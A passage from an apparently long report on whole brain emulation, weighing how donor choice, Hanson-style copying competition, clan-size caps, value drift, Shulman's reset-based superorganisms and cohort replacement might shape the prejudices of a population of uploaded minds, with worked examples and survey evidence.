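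The best argument for a single donor is that the laboratory could be very selective. It could take the lowest scorer out of 1,000 and spend its whole budget on checking that person's history. Suppose again that 100 of the 1,000 are serious discriminators and that the test correlates with behaviour at only 0.10. The lowest scorer would have about a 5 percent chance of being one of them. If the laboratory took the 20 lowest scorers, each would have about a 6 percent chance, and there would be a roughly 70 percent chance that at least one was a serious discriminator. A single donor would also be easier to study afterwards. Once the laboratory knew that Maureen's copies underrated older people, it could give them all a fixed scoring sheet.

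But if only one donor is chosen and that choice is bad, every emulation will be affected. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that even one uploaded brain could become a vast population. With one donor, there would be a 5 percent chance that every emulation came from a serious discriminator. With 20 donors copied equally, the chance that more than half of the emulations came from serious discriminators would be less than one in a million.

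Milder prejudices also do more harm when every decision-maker has the same one. Greenwald and colleagues consider two groups facing a series of hurdles, where people in one group have a 99 percent chance of clearing each hurdle and people in the other have a 98 percent chance. After 25 hurdles, the share who have cleared them all is 17 percentage points lower in the second group. If Maureen's copies ran recruitment at every hospital, a 63-year-old might meet the same slight doubt about older people and computers at each one. With varied donors, some recruiters would have no such doubt, and a colleague who thought differently might challenge Maureen's copy about the software course.

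The one-in-a-million figure depends on the donors' faults being independent, and they might not be. Twenty donors who passed the same panel could all share its blind spots, as seven astronauts did. Donors from different cultures would be less likely to share a prejudice, but they could be hostile to one another, and their emulations would have to work together. A laboratory that chose such donors would need to test how they treated each other's groups, which the shared house might do better than any questionnaire.

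## How would unequal copying change the mix of values?

A laboratory that scanned twenty donors with different outlooks would get a mixed population only if it ran similar numbers of copies of each. Hanson has argued since 1994 that market competition would prevent this. If copying is cheap and legal, he expects a few donors to end up with enormous numbers of copies and the others with hardly any.

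### Hanson's argument

Hanson begins by imagining that somebody offers to pay for a copy of an uploaded contract lawyer. The original would keep her job, spouse and belongings, and the copy would start without them. Hanson thinks the lawyer might agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living, which would depend on whether it could earn enough for some minimum standard of living. If wages were well above that minimum, she might agree even if the copy had to borrow money to buy its own hardware.

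Now suppose the offers keep coming:

1. As long as the going wage is above her minimum, she agrees to more copies.
2. Each copy looks for work as a contract lawyer, which pushes the wage down.
3. Lawyers with higher minimums stop making copies, and many of them lose their jobs.
4. The wage settles near the lowest minimum of any capable upload, and a large share of all contract lawyers are copies of that one upload.

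Most uploads could refuse to be copied without changing the result. A few willing ones would be enough, provided there were too many of them to collude to keep wages high. Trades that no upload knew would take longer to fill, because copies would have to borrow money while training.

Suppose the laboratory has also scanned the four colleagues who took the implicit association test with Maureen, and all five work as recruiters. Running a copy costs $1,000 a year.

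| Donor | Lowest wage at which they agree to a copy | Implicit preference for the young |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | $20,000 | 0.7 |
| Dev | $15,000 | 0.1 |
| Maureen | $12,000 | 0.4 |
| Tom | $6,000 | 0.2 |
| Rosa | $3,000 | 0.6 |

Recruiters earn $50,000 at the start, so all five donors agree to new copies. Ann stops when the wage reaches $20,000, and Dev, Maureen and Tom stop later. Below $6,000 only Rosa still agrees. By the time the wage reaches $3,000, nearly every recruiter is a copy of Rosa, and the average score has risen from 0.4 to 0.6. Rosa's copies took over the job because she needs less money than the others to think a life worth living, not because anyone picked her for her attitude to older people. If Dev had needed the least, the average would have fallen to 0.1.

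Hanson expects copying to favor clans that invest for the highest long-term return and give up luxuries that don't make them more productive, not to make uploads as poor as possible. Uploads who were shy about copying would lose out, and so would those who made copies just because they liked the company, since they would run short of money. The winning clans would also be calm about ending a copy. To them, a copy that failed and lost its hardware would be little worse than forgetting a party because they had been too drunk.

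In *The Age of Em*, Hanson predicts that wages will fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful small changes to their minds. He expects most wages to then go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each made up of the copies of one person. In 1994 he had thought a few dozen might be enough. If scanning stayed expensive while copying was cheap, the first uploads would have a long head start in experience, and billions of their copies might fill almost every kind of job.

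Copies of one person think alike, which would work against concentration in some trades. Hanson considers this a handicap in creative work, but he thinks a large supply of standard workers might do well in contract law because customers would know what they were getting.

The argument also depends on employers wanting human minds. *The Age of Em* assumes that other kinds of artificial intelligence will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive, which already looks doubtful. There may therefore be few emulations, but even a few thousand copies could come mostly from one or two donors.

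### Separating selection from change

Hanson's competition rewards attitudes to work, money and copying. Prejudice moves with them only if the donors who win happen to be more or less prejudiced than the donors who lose. A formula by George Price, now known as the Price equation, states this exactly. Let z be a clan's average prejudice. Let g be its growth divided by the average growth of all clans, so that a clan with a g of 2 has multiplied twice as much as the average. Then:

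change in average prejudice = Cov(g, z) + E(g × Δz)

The covariance, Cov(g, z), measures selection among clans. It is positive if the more prejudiced clans grew faster, negative if they grew more slowly, and zero if growth was unrelated to prejudice. In the second term, Δz is the change in prejudice within a clan, and E is the average over clans, weighted by their original size. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* explains that, in living things, the first term arises because parents have different numbers of offspring, and the second because offspring don't perfectly resemble their parents. *Price's equation made clear* treats the second term as covering every change that doesn't come from changing frequencies. For emulations, it would include copying errors, new experiences and deliberate editing.

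An exact copy starts with the same prejudices as its original, so Δz is zero at first. *The Price equation program* (2018) shows that the covariance term then accounts for the whole change in the average.

Take the five recruiters at the moment when the wage has fallen to $5,000. Each donor started with a fifth of the copies. Suppose Rosa now has 50 percent, Tom has 20 percent, and the other three have 10 percent each. Their values of g are 2.5 for Rosa, 1 for Tom and 0.5 for the rest. If nobody's attitude had changed, the new average score would be:

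0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.7) = 0.46

Selection has therefore added 0.06 to the original 0.40. But suppose the Rosas have been working with some excellent older recruiters, and their score has dropped from 0.6 to 0.5. The second term is 2.5 × (−0.1), divided by five clans, or −0.05. The average ends up at 0.41, so anyone who looked only at the averages would conclude that almost nothing had happened.

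Selection could also happen inside a clan. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026), which models how groups manage resources, divides the selection term into selection between groups and selection between the individuals in them. An employer who had a hundred Rosas and made all future copies from the one with the best results that year would be selecting between individuals. The hundred Rosas would differ only in what had happened to them since the scan, so there would usually be less variation for selection to act on than there is between Rosa and Dev.

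The equation can't forecast the next period. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* points out that it only rearranges numbers the user already has, and the covariance may be different next time. Among the recruiters, the covariance would eventually have to change, because once every copy was a Rosa, there would be no differences between clans for selection to act on.

### Does willingness to work cheaply go with prejudice?

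Rosa's score rose to dominance by luck, but across many donors there might be a real link between frugality and prejudice. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* writes the Price equation for two traits, which is what this question needs. If the two traits are related in a straight line, and competition acts on prejudice only through frugality, then:

shift in prejudice = correlation × shift in frugality

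Suppose competition raises average frugality by 2 standard deviations. If the correlation between frugality and prejudice is 0.1, average prejudice rises by 0.2 standard deviations. If the correlation is −0.1, prejudice falls by the same amount, and if there is no correlation, it doesn't change.

Nobody has measured this correlation, and the clues conflict. Hanson expects the successful clans to be agreeable, and agreeable people tend to report less prejudice. He also expects emulations to be poor and therefore to favour what he calls farmer values, caring more about honour, order, hierarchy and religion than people in rich countries do now, and less about sharing, travel and variety. In Schwartz's terms, that sounds like more tradition and conformity and less stimulation. Living people who care a lot about convention and order tend to report more prejudice, at least against groups they see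 as unconventional.

Caplan rejects the link between poverty and farmer values. In a 2016 review for Econlib, an economics website, he wrote that income has almost no correlation with conservatism, and that richer people are more liberal on social questions but more conservative on economic ones. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he had relied on comparisons between nations, where culture and wealth are strongly related. Both could be right about their own data. If poverty makes existing copies more traditional, the change belongs in the second term of the Price equation, and it would happen even if every clan grew at the same rate.

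People might also accept copying at low wages for different reasons. One donor might love being alive so much that almost any life seems worth having, while another might not care what happens to copies. The second attitude sounds worse for the people around the donor, although it isn't a prejudice against any group. If most capable donors were willing to accept low wages, selecting for willingness would make little difference, and competition would mostly favour ability.

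### How many donors would the population really have?

Even if frugality had no connection with prejudice, unequal copying would strengthen the founder effect. Animal breeders have a way to measure this. A rare horse breed may descend from fifty animals, but if one stallion sired half the foals, the breed has less variety than that number suggests. *Genetic analysis of the endangered Cleveland Bay horse* therefore calculates an effective number of founders, the number of founders contributing equally that would produce the same diversity. *Pedigree-based analyses of changes in genetic variability in three major swine breeds* notes that the effective number is usually lower than the actual number, because breeders favour some animals over others.

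Applied to emulations, with w as each clan's share of the population:

effective number of donors = 1 / Σw²

Suppose there are eight donors. One has 30 percent of the copies and the other seven have 10 percent each:

1 / (0.3² + 7 × 0.1²) = 1 / (0.09 + 0.07) = 6.25

The same sum gives the size of the accidents to expect. If the donors are a random draw as far as prejudice goes, and their clans grow for unrelated reasons, the average prejudice of the emulations will typically differ from that of the people they were drawn from by:

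√(Σw²) = √0.16 = 0.4 standard deviations

The difference could be in either direction, and about one time in three it would be larger than 0.4 standard deviations, which is 8 points on a feeling thermometer with a standard deviation of 20. Making more copies wouldn't reduce the difference, because a billion copies of eight people still have only those eight people's attitudes.

| Population | Effective donors | Typical accidental shift |
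|---|---|---|
| One donor | 1 | 1.00 |
| One clan with 70 percent, one with 30 percent | 1.7 | 0.76 |
| One clan with 30 percent, seven with 10 percent | 6.25 | 0.40 |
| Eight equal clans | 8 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 clans, the second half as big as the first, the third a third as big, and so on | 34 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 equal clans | 1,000 | 0.03 |

In the unequal version of Hanson's 1,000 clans, the largest clan would have 13 percent of all copies, and the population would be about as exposed to accidents as one copied equally from 34 donors. This pattern isn't an outlandish assumption, since city sizes in many countries roughly follow it.

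Averages for the whole population may also hide the problem, because Hanson expects clans to take over particular professions. If 70 percent of recruiters were Rosas and 30 percent were Toms, a 63-year-old looking for a job would face an effective number of donors of 1.7, however many clans there were in law or accounting.

The horse study also warns that its method assumes the founders were unrelated, which is probably untrue. Donors who all came from the cryonics lists might likewise share attitudes, and scanning more people from those lists wouldn't correct that.

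In the example above, selection for frugality moved average prejudice by 0.2 standard deviations because the two traits had a correlation of 0.1. With 6.25 effective donors, chance would typically cause a shift twice as large. With 1,000 equal clans, chance would cause almost no shift, so even the effect of a weak correlation would be noticeable.

### How fast would one clan take over?

Suppose a clan starts with 1 percent of the population, so that it has one copy for every 99 rivals. If it grows s times faster than they do, its ratio to them after the rivals have doubled n times is:

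(1/99) × 2^(s × n)

Here s is the extra growth as a fraction, so 5 percent is 0.05. The clan makes up half the population when the ratio reaches 1, after n = log₂(99)/s ≈ 6.63/s doublings.

| Extra growth | Doublings of its rivals before the clan reaches half | Its share after 24 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 663 | 1.2% |
| 5 percent | 133 | 2.3% |
| 20 percent | 33 | 22% |

Hanson expects the economy to double in less than a month but the whole era to last only a year or two. At one doubling a month, two years would allow 24 doublings. If the doubling time were two weeks, two years would be long enough for the clan with a 20 percent advantage to make up more than half the population, but the clan with a 5 percent advantage would still make up only about 6 percent.

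Caplan thinks monthly doubling is Hanson's "single craziest claim", because zoning, regulation and shortages of resources would slow growth. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's present growth rate, which would mean growth of around 6 percent a year. If the clans could grow only as fast as the economy, 33 doublings at that rate would take nearly 400 years.

These figures are for rivals that keep growing, and selection would be faster if the rivals stopped. In Hanson's model, donors whose minimum is above the wage stop making copies. A clan that kept growing while its rivals stayed the same size would go from 1 percent to half in fewer than seven doublings. Competition over who will accept the lowest wage could therefore end within months, even in an economy where smaller advantages had little effect.

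Competition would therefore remove a prejudice in the time that Hanson allows only if the prejudice slowed a clan's growth substantially. Maureen's clan leaves capable older people off the software course, and her employers may lose by it. But if this mistake slowed the clan's growth by only 1 percent, a fairer rival would need 663 doublings to grow from 1 percent of the population to half of it.

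### Would employers copy the most docile people?

Caplan accepts that a tiny group of donors would supply most emulations, but thinks Hanson is wrong about which group. In his review for Econlib, he asks why employers wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics who have little personal life and never complain.

*Robin's Turing Test*, a later post by Caplan, gives his reasons more fully. He argues that most people wouldn't regard emulations as human, so the law wouldn't protect them. Humans guided by self-interest would decide at the outset which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. Owners of human slaves often had to offer rewards because they couldn't tell how much work a slave was capable of. An emulation's owner could find out by making a few dozen copies, giving them life-or-death reasons to excel, and holding every later copy to the same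 standard. Docile copies would be cheaper still, because an owner wouldn't have to spend anything on frightening them into obedience.

Hanson replies that workers have varied widely in the past while remaining recognisably human. Between about 1820 and 1850, for example, men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week on average. He expects emulations to be only somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people are now. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em* he adds that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and he challenges Caplan to name any who are. In *My Caplan Turing Test* he argues that extreme docility would be worth selecting for only if rebellions were frequent and expensive, and that free workers would then be better value.

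Caplan replies, again on Econlib, that research on motivating workers deals with people who can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and they built a bomb quickly while fearing execution. This is a striking example, but only one, and Caplan grants that Soviet and Nazi slave labour was usually unproductive. He argues that this was because the camps existed mainly to crush enemies.

Hanson then read some of the economics of slavery and reported in *The Future of Slavery* that he had found no data on docility. Buyers in the American South paid more for men, for people with artisan skills and for a guarantee that a slave wouldn't run away. A guarantee against escape seems at least loosely related to docility, so these prices don't clearly count against Caplan. The economic historian Bradley Hansen thought Hanson's review too hasty, and in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) he calls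 some of its statements "simply wrong". Hanson's estimate that slaves made up about 10 percent of the population of the American South is doubtful. The 1860 census counted nearly 4 million enslaved people among some 12 million inhabitants of the slave states, or about a third.

Hanson's best point may be in *Caplan Debate Status*, which argues that because the first scans would destroy the brain, donors would have to expect decent treatment for their copies, unless the laboratory killed people against their will. But this protects copies only while the promise of decent treatment is kept. Hanson concedes that if slavery were legal, one enslaved emulation could supply a whole sector with copies.

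The dispute matters less for prejudice than it seems to. According to Hanson's review, docility is most strongly associated with neuroticism, and also with higher agreeableness and lower openness to new experience. Among living people, those low in openness tend to report more prejudice and agreeable people less, so selecting for docility would push prejudice in both directions. Docility would have a clearer effect on what the copies did, because they would act on their owner's prejudices rather than their own. If a hospital told a docile recruiter to turn away everyone over sixty, the recruiter would probably do it, whatever its own attitude to older people.

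Others fear that competition would remove nearly everything except work. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes a future of non-stop drudgery in which the activities that make life worth living no longer help anyone survive. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, expects employers to use drugs and small brain changes until emulations think only about their current task. Hanson answers in *Alexander on Age of Em* that workers who take breaks get more done, that wandering minds notice hidden problems, and that friendships and office politics help people get ahead. Most of a donor's other attitudes would also survive the competition if Hanson is right. If Alexander is right, a recruiter with no life outside work might lose many of its dislikes, but it could easily keep the belief that older people can't use the records software, because it would use that belief every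 day.

### Could the law keep clans small?

The bioethicist James Hughes attacked Hanson's 1994 paper in a book, and the two argued about it by email in 2006. In the emails, Hughes says that the competition Hanson describes would weed out every upload who might want a union or a minimum wage, and he objects that Hanson treats this as inevitable. Governments could create different pressures by limiting work to 50 hours a week, banning drugs that make workers loyal, requiring uploads to spend 30 percent of their computing time on themselves, and controlling how many copies anyone makes.

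Hanson denies recommending the outcome. He says he was describing the case with little regulation, which economists usually analyse first. He also thinks the only way to stop the selection is to limit the number of copies of each upload, with controls far harsher than China's population policy at the time.

He argues that a minimum wage alone would invite cheating. Suppose that hardware for an upload costs $1 a year and the minimum wage is $100 a year. John Smith, an upload, wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally would cost $1 million a year, while running 10,000 secret copies of himself would cost $10,000 plus the expense of hiding the computers. The copies would be unlikely to report him. To catch him, inspectors might have to check every computer in the world that could run an upload efficiently. Hughes agrees that this would take global governance, but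 he expects surveillance to become cheaper, as cameras have made it cheaper to catch speeding drivers.

Bostrom also thinks that only global coordination could reliably stop the selection. Paying every upload a basic income wouldn't work on its own, because if uploads could copy themselves freely, the number of claimants might double in days, which would bankrupt the scheme.

A minimum wage that everyone obeyed would remove the advantage of frugality, but it wouldn't make the clans more equal, because employers could still choose the most productive clan. A cap on clan size would limit concentration directly. If no clan may have more than a share m of the population, then Σw² is at most m, and the effective number of donors is at least 1/m. A cap of 1 percent would guarantee at least 100 effective donors and keep the typical accidental shift in prejudice to 0.1 standard deviations or less.

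One successful cheat could undo much of this. If John's hidden copies brought his clan to 20 percent of the population and 80 other clans had 1 percent each, the effective number of donors would fall to about 21, and the typical shift would more than double, to 0.22. The largest clan would also no longer be a random draw, since its founder was willing to break the law to make extra copies of himself.

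## Would copies keep their values over time, and would moral change slow down?

A cap on clan size would limit the number of Maureens, but each one's values could still change. Value drift is any change in a mind's values after scanning or copying. The evidence on how fast it might happen comes from surveys that ask the same living people the same questions for years.

### How much do adults' values change?

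Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 to 84 at the start. They answered questions about nine of Schwartz's ten values (all but tradition) seven times between 2008 and 2020. The typical person's 2020 ranking of the nine values correlated at 0.70 with their 2008 ranking.

People's positions relative to one another on a single value were less stable, with an average correlation of 0.44 over 12 years. But the correlation was only 0.53 between consecutive surveys, which were one to three years apart. Few people can have changed their values much in so short a time, so most of the gap between 0.53 and a perfect correlation of 1 is probably noise from a short questionnaire. If all of it is noise, dividing 0.44 by 0.53 gives a roughly corrected 12-year correlation of 0.83. In that case, someone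 who cared more about tolerance than their neighbours did in 2008 would very likely still do so in 2020.

Millennials, the youngest generation, changed most. The correlation between their values 12 years apart was 0.34, compared with 0.47 for Baby-boomers. They came to care more about benevolence, universalism, self-direction and security, and less about stimulation and power. In the oldest generation, the average importance of each value hardly changed.

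Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used two German surveys, one of 1,209 peace activists over 18 years and one of 19,566 members of the public over 26 years. People's values kept changing until about age 40. As they got older, they cared more about other people's welfare and about order and tradition, and less about success and power. However, the survey of the public measured tradition by how much people valued a happy partnership and having children, so someone who starts a family can score higher without becoming more traditional.

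At 58, Maureen is past the age when most of this change happens. Copies of a 25-year-old donor might change more.

### Do people revise their opinions or return to them?

People who change their answer to a survey question may return to the old one the next time they are asked. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, looked for lasting change in the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same American adults three times over four years. They compared two accounts. In the first, people revise their opinion and start from the new one next time. In the second, people have a settled opinion by adulthood, and their answers vary around it.

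Suppose an interviewer asks Maureen how far she agrees, from 1 to 5, that older staff should make way for younger ones. She answers 2 the first time and 4 the second. If she has revised her opinion, the best guess for her third answer is 4. If she has a settled opinion, her two answers are equally good clues to it, and the best guess is 3. Kiley and Vaisey used a formula that covers both cases:

expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

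Here α is a constant and β measures how predictable people's answers are overall. The important number is φ, the weight on the more recent answer. If φ is 0.5, people return to settled opinions, and the closer φ is to 1, the more their revisions last.

Of the 183 questions that Kiley and Vaisey tested, 75 showed no lasting change, and most values of φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6. One question asked whether a woman who had been raped should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews, and 147 of those kept the new answer in the third. If all 257 had been changing their answers at random, about 129 would have done so. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18, less than 1 percent of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. That count is a little low. If people who had really changed always kept their new answer and the rest split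 evenly, there would have been about 37 of them, still under 2 percent of the sample.

Answers to more than half of the questions about race, and more than half of those about gender, showed no lasting change. Gay rights was the main exception, with lasting change on all six questions. Kiley and Vaisey connect this with the political leaders, including Barack Obama, who endorsed same-sex marriage during those years. On some other questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, only people aged 30 or under showed lasting change.

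In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) reexamined the same questions with a different statistical method. They analysed each question separately in each group of interviewees, which gave 536 cases. A model of settled opinions fitted better in 71 percent of cases, and a model of lasting revision fitted better in 16 percent. The revision model fitted better in every group for only three questions, which were about reading a newspaper, owning a gun and going to bars rather than about opinions.

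But four years is a short time. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used surveys that ran for up to 36 years and found lasting change on 297 of 428 questions, though the changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues) examined 609 questions from five countries and also found that change is common but usually small compared with existing differences between people. Change was even smaller among Americans with a college degree, and the first donors would probably include many graduates.

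Kiley and Vaisey's method can miss changes in prejudice that a whole population shares. If everyone's answers moved by the same amount, the constant α would absorb the whole shift and φ would not reflect it. So a country could become much more tolerant, but if its people kept their places relative to one another, the method would still show settled opinions.

### What might centuries do to a mind?

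No one has lived long enough to show how values change after the first hundred years or so. Lersch's average of 0.07 standard deviations a decade gives a starting point for guesses. A copy running at 260 times human speed would live through 26 decades in a calendar year. If an attitude kept moving in one direction at the average rate, it would move 1.8 standard deviations in that year, enough to put an average person among the most or least prejudiced 4 percent. If each decade's movement were equally likely to go either way, much of it would cancel out, and the typical distance would be 0.07 × √26, or about 0.36 standard deviations. If the copy's attitudes became more stable over time, they would move less than that.

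Hanson expects copies to become more set in their ways. He thinks brains, like other complex adaptive systems, get less flexible with experience, so within a few subjective centuries an emulation could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire. In 1994, he was less sure what would go wrong, and suggested that uploads might go crazy or gradually lose the ability to learn. He also expects most working emulations to be at least 50 in subjective years, because people are most productive at about that age. Most would then be past the years in which living people's values change most.

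Whether a copy's values would stay as stable as they are in middle age depends on what causes that stability, which the surveys don't establish. Leijen and colleagues list three things that Schwartz thinks can change an adult's values: events that affect a whole society, physical decline, and personal events such as marriage or retirement. Maureen's copy would still live through wars and recessions, but it would not decline physically unless the modellers included that. Its personal events would be stranger than those of a living person. It might meet fifty copies of itself and learn days later that someone had deleted thirty of them. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warns that human motives might not last in so alien an environment. Similarly, Vaisey and Kiley say that a living person's opinion can look settled over four years and still change permanently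 if circumstances change enough.

Hanson also predicted in 1994 that copies would deliberately become different from one another. He wrote that an upload in a family of a million copies "should try all the harder to be different", including in its values. His evidence was that identical twins who live together differ much more than those raised apart. That is doubtful, because the Minnesota study of twins reared apart, published in 1990, found that identical twins raised apart were about as similar in personality and social attitudes as those raised together.

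In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes an easier way for copies to differ from each other. Most feel secure in belonging to their clan, so they put their energy into identifying with a job and a team, and each newly copied team quickly develops its own culture. One Maureen might become devoted to a team that recruits nurses and another to a team that recruits games designers, and both could keep their universalism. Their views of older applicants could still diverge, because the nursing team would hire many sixty-year-olds and the games team might never interview one.

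### Stopping drift by deleting the copy

An operator who wanted to stop the drift could reset copies often. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that groups of copies might agree to this and keep identical values for as long as they liked. He calls such a group a superorganism, meaning related emulations whose members will each sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. It would work like this:

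1. An operator saves the state of an emulation at a good moment.
2. Copies of that state go through psychological tests and staged situations while observers watch their software, until their loyalties are clear.
3. The operator starts as many further copies as the work requires. They all begin with the motives that the tests revealed.
4. After a short period of work, before experience can change those motives, the operator deletes each copy and starts a fresh one from the same saved state.

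The copies have to consent to the last step, deletion, or they would try to escape. Shulman thinks enough people could consent. Some believe that a person survives in anyone who has the same psychology, so to them deletion is like losing the memory of a day. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact replica elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Other people might believe that deletion is death but accept it for a cause, as some soldiers do.

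Shulman also gives an economic reason to expect superorganisms. People work much better at some times than at others, so an employer could save a worker at their sharpest, start a copy for each short task and delete it an hour later. He thinks this might multiply output on such tasks several times over. In a competitive market, emulations that refused deletion could not pay for their hardware. Hanson expects something similar on a smaller scale, with most emulations being temporary copies made for one short task.

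A government could staff its army, civil service and police with copies of one saved state, with perhaps one copy for every other resident. It would soon replace each copy with a fresh one, so the force's values would never drift. Shulman points out that such a force could uphold a liberal constitution as easily as a permanent tyranny. Two rival countries could also staff a joint inspection team with copies of their own people and reset the team regularly, so that the inspectors could check for banned weapons without taking home any secrets.

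The mechanism depends on the copies learning nothing that lasts. For jobs that require learning, Shulman allows for saving a new state once the emulation has learnt what it needs. But that state would also contain whatever else the emulation had picked up. If a hospital updated its saved Maureen once a year to keep her current on employment rules, her attitudes could drift from year to year nearly as freely as if it never reset her. The operator could test each new state before using it, but very small changes would add up unless the test was sensitive enough to catch them.

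### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied to Shulman in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He suspects that Shulman thinks of values as a small file that a large mind can easily store in every part of itself. But values might be impossible to separate from everything else in a mind, and they may also diverge as the parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions. Finding and removing those differences could take a lot of resources. Hanson observes that strong loyalty and shared values are common in small groups and much weaker in large ones, both in nature and in human organisations.

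He also thinks that constant resetting would reduce innovation. Copies that work at different tasks adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learnt into one mind. The copy that does best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. If one Maureen had spent ten subjective years recruiting surgeons and another had spent ten recruiting cooks, a hospital that kept only one saved state would have to discard one of them.

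Hanson thinks that property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the benefits more efficiently. An emulation could agree before it was copied that the copy would end when it could no longer pay its way, without any devotion to the group. He accepts that copies who do the same work might cooperate a little better because they share values, but he sees no reason for this to spread to a whole civilisation.

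This is a good reply to the claim that competition would produce superorganisms everywhere. It is weaker against a ruler who already has power and is willing to give up some efficiency for loyalty. A secret police force has no customers, so it can't lose them by failing to innovate, as a factory may. The ruler might even accept officers with stale skills if they could never come to sympathise with the people they watched.

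### Out of date

Resetting a mind keeps it the same while the world changes. The short story *Lena* (2021), by the pseudonymous writer qntm, is written as an encyclopaedia entry about the first scan of a human brain that could run on a computer. In the story, researchers make the scan in 2031, and people are still starting copies of it decades later. Each copy wakes with memories that stop in 2031. Its skills and its picture of the world are outdated. Industry considers the scan obsolete, but historians and linguists are increasingly interested in it.

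The story is fiction, but the same thing would happen to any saved state that operators kept using. A 63-year-old applicant in 2066 will have been born in 2003 and had a smartphone at school. A copy of Maureen from 2026 would still guess that 70 percent of applicants over sixty would struggle with the records software, and would be much more wrong than she was.

Opinions become outdated, as beliefs do. Rosenfeld reports in *Moving a Mountain* that 11.6 percent of Americans in 1988 thought same-sex couples should have a legal right to marry, and that 59.2 percent thought so by 2016. If a laboratory had saved a random sample of American adults in 1988 and reset them every night until 2016, about 88 percent of them would still not have held that opinion, and they would have gone from the large majority to the minority.

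### Where does moral change come from?

In 1972, more than 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Opinion can shift like this because people change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different views take their place. Demographers call the second process cohort replacement, where a cohort is everyone born at about the same time.

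Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, separate the two with a method that the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh published in 1989. It uses surveys from different years and needs two numbers: b₁, the yearly change in attitude among people born in the same year, and b₂, the difference in attitude between people born one year apart who answer the same survey. Then:

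change within cohorts = b₁ × years between surveys

change from replacement = b₂ × rise in the average birth year

Suppose two surveys are ten years apart and the average adult's birth year is eight years later in the second. People born a year later score 0.015 standard deviations lower on a measure of prejudice, and each cohort's score falls by 0.024 standard deviations a year. Between the surveys, the replacement of older cohorts by younger ones then lowers average prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations, and people changing their minds lowers it by another 0.24.

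A simpler calculation gives the same figure for generational replacement. If 2 percent of adults die each year, and the young adults who replace them are 0.6 standard deviations less prejudiced than those who died, average prejudice falls by 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012 standard deviations a year, or 0.12 in a decade. If nobody died and nobody came of age, this part of the change would disappear.

The share of opinion change that comes from younger generations replacing older ones varies by attitude. For same-sex marriage it is fairly small. The sociologist Dawn Baunach put it at about a third of the rise in support. *Increased Support for Same-sex Marriage in the US* (2020) analyses answers from 13,483 adults and also concludes that most of the rise happened across all ages at once. The Society Pages' *same sex different attitudes* cites Pew polls in which support rose from 17 percent in 2003 to 31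 percent in 2013 among Americans born between 1928 and 1945, and from 51 to 70 percent among Millennials. For legalising marijuana, by contrast, Kiley and Vaisey found little lasting change in individuals' views and think that recent shifts in opinion came mainly from generational replacement.

Firebaugh and James Davis found in 1988 that prejudice against Black Americans had fallen both because newer cohorts replaced older ones and because people changed their minds. In *You Would Choose Now*, Downey finds that several racial attitudes kept improving in later General Social Survey answers even after he allowed for the changing mix of cohorts, so people were still changing their minds. But each new cohort wasn't always more tolerant than the last. Unwillingness to vote for a Black presidential candidate was lowest among people born between 1946 and 1964 and may be slightly higher in later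 cohorts, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

*Less is More* concludes that younger White Americans have not meaningfully changed the overall level of racial resentment, a measure of whether people think Black Americans ask for too much and try too little. It also criticises pollsters for relying on older questions about stereotypes and keeping one's distance from Black people, which respondents may answer in ways that make them look good. If that is right, part of the apparent progress between generations is a change in what people will admit.

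Implicit biases have also changed at different rates. The psychologists Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji have tracked scores on the public test website for years, and found that bias against gay people fell a great deal, racial bias fell less, and bias against old people barely changed. So if operators froze Maureen's implicit preference for the young in 2026, they might not prevent much change, because society hasn't been losing that preference.

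### Would undying copies freeze today's prejudices?

80,000 Hours suggests that digital people could lock in values for a long time because they wouldn't die or physically age. Value lock-in means that one set of values dominates and nothing can displace it. The simplest version of the worry is that moral progress happens only as people die, so it would stop in a society where nobody died.

The table applies the sums above to four attitudes. Each number is the change in average prejudice over ten years, measured in standard deviations, and a minus sign means a fall. The sizes are invented, but the first three rows follow patterns in the surveys.

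| Kind of attitude | From replacement | From changes of mind | Total | Total if nobody is replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled by adulthood, and newcomers are more tolerant | −0.12 | 0 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Replacement supplies a third of the change, as with same-sex marriage | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.36 | −0.24 |
| Newcomers are no more tolerant, as with racial resentment | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
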